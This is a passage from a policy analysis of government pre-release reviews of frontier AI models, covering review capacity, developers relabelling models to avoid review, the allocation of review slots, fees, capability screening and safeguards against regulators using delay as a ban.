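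A regulator could also have a second team repeat a random sample of reviews and count only those that hold up:

real outflow = reviews finished × share that survive a second look

If assessors raise their output from 12 reviews to 30 by working less carefully, and only 40 percent of the results hold up, the real outflow is still 12. Repeating a tenth of the reviews takes up about a tenth of the capacity, which seems reasonable for finding out whether the count of completed reviews is reliable.

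Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* raises a more basic doubt, arguing that no amount of testing can certify a model as safe. It suggests that the American review is useful mainly because it gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities. That is a good reason not to call the result a safety certificate. Reviews can still uncover specific dangers before release, such as a model's ability to break into banks, even if other dangers remain hidden.

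### New names for old models

If a review covers all later versions, a developer can get a modest model cleared and then train it into a much stronger one under the same name. Requiring a separate review for every version will fill the queue with trivial updates. A developer could also withdraw a model as its turn approaches and release a near-copy, which would go to the back of the queue.

China's two-track system applies a full procedure to the underlying service and a lighter one to applications built on it. This works well for products but less well for models that keep learning. For those models, a regulator could require a new review when the score on a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests rises by more than a set amount, whatever the developer calls the model. De Mooy similarly wants any threshold to be combined with detection of significant changes after training. A near-copy could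 inherit the waiting time of the model it replaces, so that developers gain nothing by withdrawing a model and relabelling it.

### Who gets the scarce reviews

At the limit, 30 proposed releases compete for 12 places. Large companies are more likely to win them, since they have lawyers, contacts in government and other products to sell while they wait. Secrecy adds to their advantage. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the American framework are large, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. De Mooy adds that roughly 100 organizations have been approved for early access to models, with no published criteria for getting on the list.

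Publishing the criteria would fix part of this with little downside. De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. Governments have long published thresholds for chips and encryption while keeping their test methods secret.

Fees can pay for more reviews. If a review takes three person-years at €200,000 each, it costs €600,000, which is 2 percent of the cost of training a €30 million model. Charging that fee for 30 reviews a year would bring in €18 million. A small developer might not be able to pay, so the fee should depend on revenue, much as the EPA charges small businesses less. Hiring assessors takes time even when there is money, as the AI Office's recruiting shows. A regulator could use the fees to hire outside evaluators, provided that it assigns them itself rather than letting developers choose.

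Reviewing models by capability instead of order of arrival may help more than fees. Suppose a quick screening test shows that only eight of the 30 yearly releases, and five of the 20 models in the opening backlog, have worrying capabilities. Assessors who can do 12 reviews a year could review all eight new ones each year and clear the five old ones in 15 months. The other models could be released without taking up a review slot. The American review reportedly already works somewhat like this, covering only top-tier products from American developers. It leaves out cheaper models, including Chinese open-weight ones that are only about half a year behind. A screening test should apply to any model on the market, and some models that pass should occasionally get a full review to check what the test misses.

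A ChinaTalk analysis concludes that longer testing before release would probably preserve the American lead and might even widen it, despite the concern that delay could help foreign competitors. Chinese developers trail the United States by about seven months and gain perhaps another six or seven by learning from released American models. If American companies hold a model back for six months, Chinese developers have to wait six months longer to learn from it. The argument depends on American companies continuing to develop and use stronger models internally while they wait, and a count of releases misses those models.

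### When a limit becomes a ban

If assessors review nothing, a full backlog stops all releases. A government could therefore block new models without passing a ban, by cutting the review budget or leaving the files of companies it dislikes unreviewed. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, already worries that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the American process against companies such as Anthropic, according to Republic World. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government to respond and gives developers little scope to challenge a designation.

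De Mooy proposes a maximum review period after which a model may be released by default, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She would also require a written reason for each outcome, an appeal to another authority, and yearly statistics on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and what was decided. These rules would make it much harder for the government to use delay against a developer. But release by default sets no absolute limit on the backlog of unreviewed models, because a regulator that falls behind has to let models through. The American chemicals law worked this way for new chemicals until 2016, and Congress decided that too many had passed without anyone really examining them.

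As a compromise, the reformed law requires a refund of the company's fee if the EPA misses its deadline for a new chemical, but the company still can't start production until the EPA decides. An AI regulator could apply that rule to the few models with alarming screening results and allow default release for the rest. But refunds are a mild penalty for an agency and do little for a company whose model loses value every month. The legislature would need to guarantee a minimum number of reviews a year and fund them in advance, so that a budget dispute can't keep models off the market.
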